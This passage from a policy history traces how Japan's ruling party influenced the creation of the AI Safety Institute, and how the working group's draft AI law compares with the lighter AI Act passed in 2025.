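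One week later, on 21 December, Kishida told the AI Strategy Council that Japan would set up an AI safety institute around January. He gave it nearly the same work: researching how to evaluate AI safety, drafting standards, and cooperating with the foreign institutes. It opened in February 2024.

The AI Project Team later wrote that the government had founded the institute in line with the team's 2023 proposal. The Cabinet Office's *Direction for Strengthening AISI (Draft)* (2026) does not mention that proposal and instead traces the institute to the British summit and to Kishida's instruction at the council. The same paper reprints a later LDP proposal in full, so the Cabinet Office was not generally reluctant to credit the party.

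Although a prime minister can adopt an idea in a week, Kishida already had a name, a purpose and an opening date for the institute, which suggests that officials had started work on it before 14 December. The party may have told them what it wanted before then, since the agenda for its 7 December session, where the communications ministry reported on the G7, already refers to submitting a party proposal. The most likely explanation is that the party and the government were both following the British and American example, and that the party's request affected the timing at most.

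The institute formally met the request for a cross-ministry body. It is part of the industry ministry's Information-technology Promotion Agency and works with thirteen government bodies and five research organisations, but it was given few staff of its own.

### Requests for things already under way

Several requests in the party's second white paper were for things the government was already doing. The clearest case is the AI Guidelines for Business. On 11 April 2024 the team asked the government to publish them promptly, but also noted in the same paper that publication was imminent. The government published them that month.

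On AI development, the team also wanted state support for companies building foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind services like ChatGPT. It wanted developers to cooperate better with data owners and to share more know-how with each other. GENIAC had begun to offer all of this two months earlier, and the industry ministry had briefed the team in November on support for model development.

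The team asked for the AISI to have a high-level network with foreign institutes and to work on evaluation methods, including red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The institute has since joined an international network, where it leads work on joint testing, and has published guides to evaluation and red teaming. But Kishida had already announced cooperation abroad and research on evaluation as the institute's tasks, so these results are weak evidence that the white paper influenced the government.

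The team also wanted the institute to produce teaching materials for people such as chief AI officers. Kishida had not named this among the institute's tasks, so this smaller request is a better test of whether the party added anything to the government's plans. By April 2026 the institute had published a guidebook for chief AI officers, which is at least consistent with the party having done so.

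The team also asked the government to give the institute enough money and staff, but the government did much less on this recommendation. In a comparison the Cabinet Office drew up around the beginning of 2026, the AISI had 31 staff, including people on loan from other organisations, and ¥380 million from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024. Its British counterpart had more than 200 staff and had started with £100 million. The Cabinet Office wrote that the Japanese institute lacked the resources to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself, and that it had produced only guides for companies. The institute also relied on the work of partner institutes, and had presented some of it abroad under its own name.

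### Sixty staff or two hundred

On 19 December 2025, the LDP and Prime Minister Takaichi both called for a larger AI Safety Institute. In the LDP's *Urgent Proposal on Strengthening the AI Safety Institute* (2025), the party's AI and web3 subcommittee, which had taken over the AI Project Team's subject, asked for 60 staff as a first step and named the British institute as the benchmark. Takaichi, who had attended the council's first meeting as Kishida's science minister, told her ministers to aim for 200, the same number as in Britain. The Cabinet Office listed both requests on one page of its response.

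The party and Takaichi made their statements on the same day, so the dates don't show who influenced whom. Both chose Britain as the model and wanted Japan to host an international AI summit, so they or their staff had probably talked beforehand. Officials from the ministries involved had also been discussing the institute informally since May. Again, the money came before the request. The party asked the government to make proper use of the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, which already included ¥8.8 billion for the institute, more than twenty times the previous year's amount.

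In its April 2026 plan, the Cabinet Office wrote that the institute was moving quickly from 30 staff to 60 because of both Takaichi's instruction and the party's proposal. Its roadmap sets targets of 60 staff in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, but gives no date for reaching 200. This is unusually direct evidence of influence, since a government office named a party proposal as a reason for the increase and used the party's figure of 60. However, officials could have suggested 60 to the politicians as a number they could reach, which is plausible because the party regularly consults them.

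The party's other requests for the institute were moving more slowly that April. It had wanted every ministry to send staff, but the Cabinet Office was arranging about thirteen secondments from the ministries it considered necessary. The party had also wanted the Cabinet Office to share formal responsibility for the institute with the industry ministry. That required a change in the law, which officials were still studying.

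## The party's draft AI law and the law Japan passed

The AI Project Team was interested in legislation from the start. In the 2023 White Paper, it argued that Japan would lose more than it gained from a framework entirely different from those of Europe and the United States. It asked the government to study legislation in its three risk areas: human rights, national security and democracy.

In their provisional summary of May 2023, the council's experts wrote that developers and service providers should first follow existing law and guidelines, and that the government should consider new measures where these fell short. For the time being, they expected the current offences of fraud and unauthorised computer access to cover crimes committed with AI, and defamation and obstruction of business to cover fake images. They suggested leaving security questions to specialist departments where secrecy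 required it, so they did little on security, one of the party's three areas.

According to CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains*, the immediate aim was still voluntary action by companies. But the experts rejected a simple choice between hard and soft law and had not ruled out a statute.

### The working-group draft

The most detailed proposal for a binding law came from the party's side. On 16 February 2024, five volunteers from the working group, including council member Atsushi Okada, presented the AI Project Team with an outline of a Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI. The outline was a set of 19 slides rather than a bill drafted in articles. A law firm's English account, Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's *Publishing of a Working Draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (2024), describes the outline as a private proposal.

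The volunteers argued that the EU, the United States and China were all moving from guidelines to binding law on the most powerful models, while Japan still relied mainly on soft law. This was less clear for the United States than for the EU and China. The volunteers acknowledged that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 bound only federal agencies, but they pointed to a rule the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. It would require cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained certain powerful models, with criminal penalties for violations.

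Under the draft law, the government would first have designated certain companies as "specified AI foundation model developers", based on the scale and purpose of their models. Atsumi & Sakai's institute wrote that the volunteers did not mean to include small models or start-ups. The volunteers had not decided how to measure scale, though they suggested the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) or the amount of training data. They also had not decided whether companies would have to notify the government themselves, or whether the law would apply only to models used in services offered in Japan. They listed the justification for regulating foundation model developers as another open question.

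A designated developer would then have had to set up internal systems for seven tasks:

- testing AI for particularly high-risk areas, both in-house and with outsiders
- sharing information about risks with other companies and the government
- investing in cybersecurity to protect unreleased model weights, the parameter values that make up a trained model
- having third parties find and report vulnerabilities
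- telling users when content comes from generative AI
- publishing what the AI can do and where its limits are
- promoting research on the risks of AI to society

The volunteers based this list on eight voluntary commitments that 15 companies had made to the US government in 2023, leaving out only the promise to develop AI for society's greatest challenges. The large American developers had therefore already promised to do nearly everything on the list, but Japan could have enforced it.

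The law would have stated the seven duties in general terms, and companies or industry bodies would have written the detailed standards and codes of conduct, such as how often to test a model. The volunteers took this arrangement, called co-regulation, from the EU, where the AI Act sets general requirements and private standards bodies work out the technical details. They also cited a Japanese precedent, the law on the transparency of digital platforms. They did not copy the EU's bans on certain kinds of AI, and according to Atsumi & Sakai's institute, they did not envisage immediately prohibiting or restricting models because of their content.

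Developers would have reported regularly to the government, or to a third party such as the AI Safety Institute, on their compliance. The government would have reviewed the reports, published its assessment and sometimes asked for corrections. If a developer neglected its duties or an incident occurred, officials could have demanded further reports and inspected its premises. The volunteers proposed surcharges and criminal penalties for companies that broke their reporting duties or disobeyed orders, but did not set the amounts. They noted that the EU's fines went up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

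### What the party endorsed

The party's project team did not adopt all of this. In the 2024 White Paper, it kept voluntary guidelines as the basis of Japanese policy and, drawing on the thinking behind the volunteers' draft, asked the government for a minimum legal framework for models with extremely high risks. The team attached the outline as an annex but left the government to decide, after studying developments abroad and in the Hiroshima AI Process, which models to cover and what duties to impose.

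The party wanted some legally binding rules, but it had not committed to the seven duties, the inspections or the penalties. The politicians wrote that some binding duties on safety and transparency were necessary for AI that could threaten public safety. They also asked ministries to consider whether laws on medicine, finance and self-driving cars needed changes.

### From the officials' paper to the Act

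In November 2023, three months before the volunteers' presentation, the government's AI Strategy Team began studying how to make companies follow the guidelines, according to its paper *On the Approach to AI Regulation* (2024). It was responding to complaints that voluntary rules might not reduce the risks enough and that healthy competition might require regulation.

Each side also knew something about the other's work. On 31 January 2024, the Cabinet Office briefed the AI Project Team on regulation abroad. Naoto Ikegai, a law professor and one of the five volunteers, spoke about European and American law at the same session.

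The officials presented their paper to the council on 22 May 2024. They wanted to avoid regulating developers of low-risk AI, many of them start-ups and researchers. For developers of large general-purpose models, they saw a need to examine whether a law should require internal safety systems and disclosure. Such a law could set the basic duties, and a specialist body such as the AI Safety Institute could write the details with companies. Any law would also have to cover foreign developers serving Japan.

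This was close to the volunteers' proposal. The officials had the same companies in mind, also favoured co-regulation and cited the same example of European standards. But they did not mention the draft, and they could have taken all these ideas directly from the EU and the United States. Unlike the party six weeks earlier, they did not recommend a law.

The council's members supported the paper. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, one said critics of legal rules were often arguing about different things, because nobody had specified what "high risk" meant or which rules would be appropriate. Another said companies should not have to do business in a legal grey area. Hideki Murai, by then deputy chief cabinet secretary, promised to continue the study with academics, companies and users.

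The Cabinet Office's study group on AI legislation first met on 2 August 2024. Its members included Ikegai and Keiji Tonomura, who had helped write the draft and could bring the volunteers' ideas to the group. But the group also had other influences. Susumu Hirano, a law professor whose slides *The AI Bill and the AI Legislation Study Group* (2025) list his government posts, had also served on the council that wrote Japan's principles for human-centred AI. The group heard from 15 researchers, companies and others.

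The government published a draft of the interim report on 26 December and took comments until 23 January 2025, according to *Reading the New AI Act* (2025), a newsletter by Fukuoka, a lawyer at Nishimura & Asahi. The final version followed on 4 February. In its overview, the council and the study group proposed a stronger lead office, a national plan and government guidelines, based on the Hiroshima process, that companies would cooperate with. The government would also investigate problems, advise companies and inform the public. Ministries would deal with AI in essential services under each industry's laws.

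The overview does not provide for designating developers, requiring reports or imposing penalties, and it leaves further rules for later study. This means the government dropped the idea of binding duties for the largest developers from its main proposals sometime between May and December 2024.

The cabinet sent its bill to the Diet on 28 February, and the Diet passed the AI Act in May. The Act took full effect on 1 September 2025. Article 7 is effectively the only one of its 28 articles that addresses companies, according to One Asia Lawyers Group's *Japan's AI Legislation* (2026).

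### The draft and the Act compared

| | Working-group draft, February 2024 | AI Act of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Designated developers of large foundation models | AI research, development and use in general |
| Duties of companies | Seven duties, based on the American commitments | A general duty to cooperate with government measures |
| Detailed standards | Companies or industry bodies write them | The government issues non-binding guidelines under Article 13 |
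| Reporting | Regular reports on compliance | No regular reports; the government can request information |
| State powers | Designate developers, review reports, ask for corrections, inspect premises | Investigate, advise and inform the public under Article 16 |
| Penalties | Surcharges and criminal penalties, amounts undecided | None |

The Act covers far more companies than the draft would have, but requires much less of them. They are most alike in promoting AI. The volunteers' outline began with support for responsible AI use, including research subsidies, training for specialists and a stronger AI Safety Institute. The Act has the government promote research and use through a national plan. It leaves out most of the volunteers' rules for developers. The nearest equivalent to those rules is Article 16, which lets the government investigate a problem and ask a company for information,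 but not punish a company that refuses.

One Asia Lawyers warned companies against assuming they could ignore the Act. The government's new AI headquarters adopted the Article 13 guidelines in December 2025, and the AI Guidelines for Business were last updated in March 2026. Together, the two sets of guidelines describe the conduct the government expects. A company that depends on government contracts or a good reputation may well comply, but a developer with little business in Japan has less reason to.

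The Act may also change. In July 2026, the cabinet approved a second national AI plan that commits the government to actively and continually reviewing its AI rules, including the Act.

### The case for binding duties

The volunteers' best argument came from one of their two scenarios, in which a large American developer voluntarily gives Japan some information while everything is going well. When something goes wrong, the company deals first with American and European regulators, who have legal powers over it. Those regulators learn the details, while Japan gets less information, and gets it later, which could allow the harm to spread.

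In the other scenario, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima process offers a powerful model in Japan. The volunteers feared that the government would know nothing about the model's specifications, training data or security, and so could not even assess the risk.

The party still makes the first argument. In *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), the Liberal Democratic Party's AI and web3 subcommittee wrote that "Japan must not suffer information disadvantage in an emergency" compared with the United States, Europe and China. The subcommittee also thought that waiting for a serious accident before starting to legislate would be too slow.

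The second scenario is a less convincing argument for the draft. The officials noted in May 2024 that rules might be hard to enforce online against developers who ignored them. A foreign company that refuses to cooperate voluntarily might also ignore a Japanese designation, unless the government could restrict its service. Binding duties would probably have worked best on the large American companies, which have customers and offices in Japan.

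### The case for a lighter law

The software industry objected to several of the duties. In its comments on the draft, BSA (2024), a trade group whose members include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and IBM, supported the aim of protecting people's rights while developing AI. But it argued that the law should instead concentrate on high-risk uses, such as decisions about jobs, loans or medical treatment, because the risk depends on how people use a model. It also warned that the capabilities of foundation models were changing too quickly for the government to define them confidently in law.

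BSA feared that broad reporting duties would flood regulators with documents and expose companies' confidential information. It asked the party to drop the requirements for outside testing and for third parties to find vulnerabilities. It argued that companies could have an independent team of their own employees test a model, and that outside audits did not yet have enough common standards.

BSA's members had an obvious interest in avoiding these duties, but the point about standards was serious. The volunteers were relying on the private sector to write standards that mostly did not exist yet. But in-house testing would not have solved the problem in the volunteers' first scenario, because Japan would still have depended on what the company chose to share.

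The officials recorded arguments that regulation could make people more confident about using AI, but also that it would cost companies money and might have a "chilling effect" on their business. They also warned that regulators who did not understand opaque AI systems could become dependent on the companies they were supposed to supervise, which is a reason to hire experts at least as much as a reason for a lighter law.

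The Cabinet Office argued in its summary of the bill that Japan was falling behind. Private investment in AI in 2023 was about $0.7 billion in Japan and $67.2 billion in the United States. Only 9% of people in Japan used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States and 56% in China.

The same summary also reports that only 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules made AI safe to use, and that 77% thought AI needed regulation, a higher share than in the United States, Germany or China. These answers support the case for stricter rules and make it hard to argue that public opinion required a law without penalties. They do not show that the public wanted the volunteers' draft in particular, since respondents may have been thinking of fraud or fake images.

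### Why the government chose the lighter law

As Fukuoka summarised the government's reasons for legislating, Japan needed to promote innovation because it was behind, and it needed rules because the public was increasingly anxious. The council gave similar reasons in the interim report. These reasons explain well why the government avoided broad regulation, but less well why it left out duties for a few very large developers, most of which would probably have been foreign.

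The change of president in Washington cannot explain the interim report's core proposals through the new administration's actions, because the draft of 26 December 2024 already contained them and Donald Trump did not return to office until 20 January 2025. His return did weaken the volunteers' argument that Japan should not be the only major country without binding rules, since he opposed Biden's approach. The council and the study group may have anticipated a change after Trump won the election in early November, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

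The timing fits the change of prime minister a little better. Kishida left office two months after the study group's first meeting, and his successor, Shigeru Ishiba, was in office when the council adopted the report. But Ishiba appointed Masaaki Taira, who had chaired the AI Project Team, as digital minister, so he probably did not want to shut out the party's ideas on AI. Kishida's government had also never promised binding duties, and its officials had said only that the question needed study.

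The study group heard from some companies, which may have persuaded it. BSA's comments show what part of the industry wanted, but not whether they changed anyone's mind in government.

The most likely explanation is that the government stayed close to the position it had held since May 2023, which was to prefer existing laws and voluntary guidelines. It considered binding duties in 2024 but did not commit to them. The drafters had seats on the council and the study group, but these were not enough to persuade the government to change course.

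### The party's position in 2026

The party now describes the outcome as a success. In *AI White Paper 2.0*, the LDP's subcommittee wrote that the volunteers' draft "became the foundation of the AI Act". This claim is plausible for the general idea of a basic law and for the parts on promoting AI, but not for the rules on developers, the draft's most distinctive part.

The subcommittee asked the Cabinet Office to examine stronger measures, including penalties, against "bad-faith operators" that do not comply with requests under Article 16. It also wanted the office to keep examining whether operators of AI that is especially important as social infrastructure should report on their safety arrangements, an idea it attributed to the volunteers' draft.

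Both requests are more cautious than the draft, in which the volunteers had proposed regular reports and penalties as parts of a law. The subcommittee asked officials only to study them. For now, it wants the Cabinet Office to make active use of Article 16 as it stands. For example, if an AI service frequently produces copies of copyrighted works, the subcommittee wants officials to ask the provider about its training data and its efforts to prevent further copying, and then to issue guidance under the Act.
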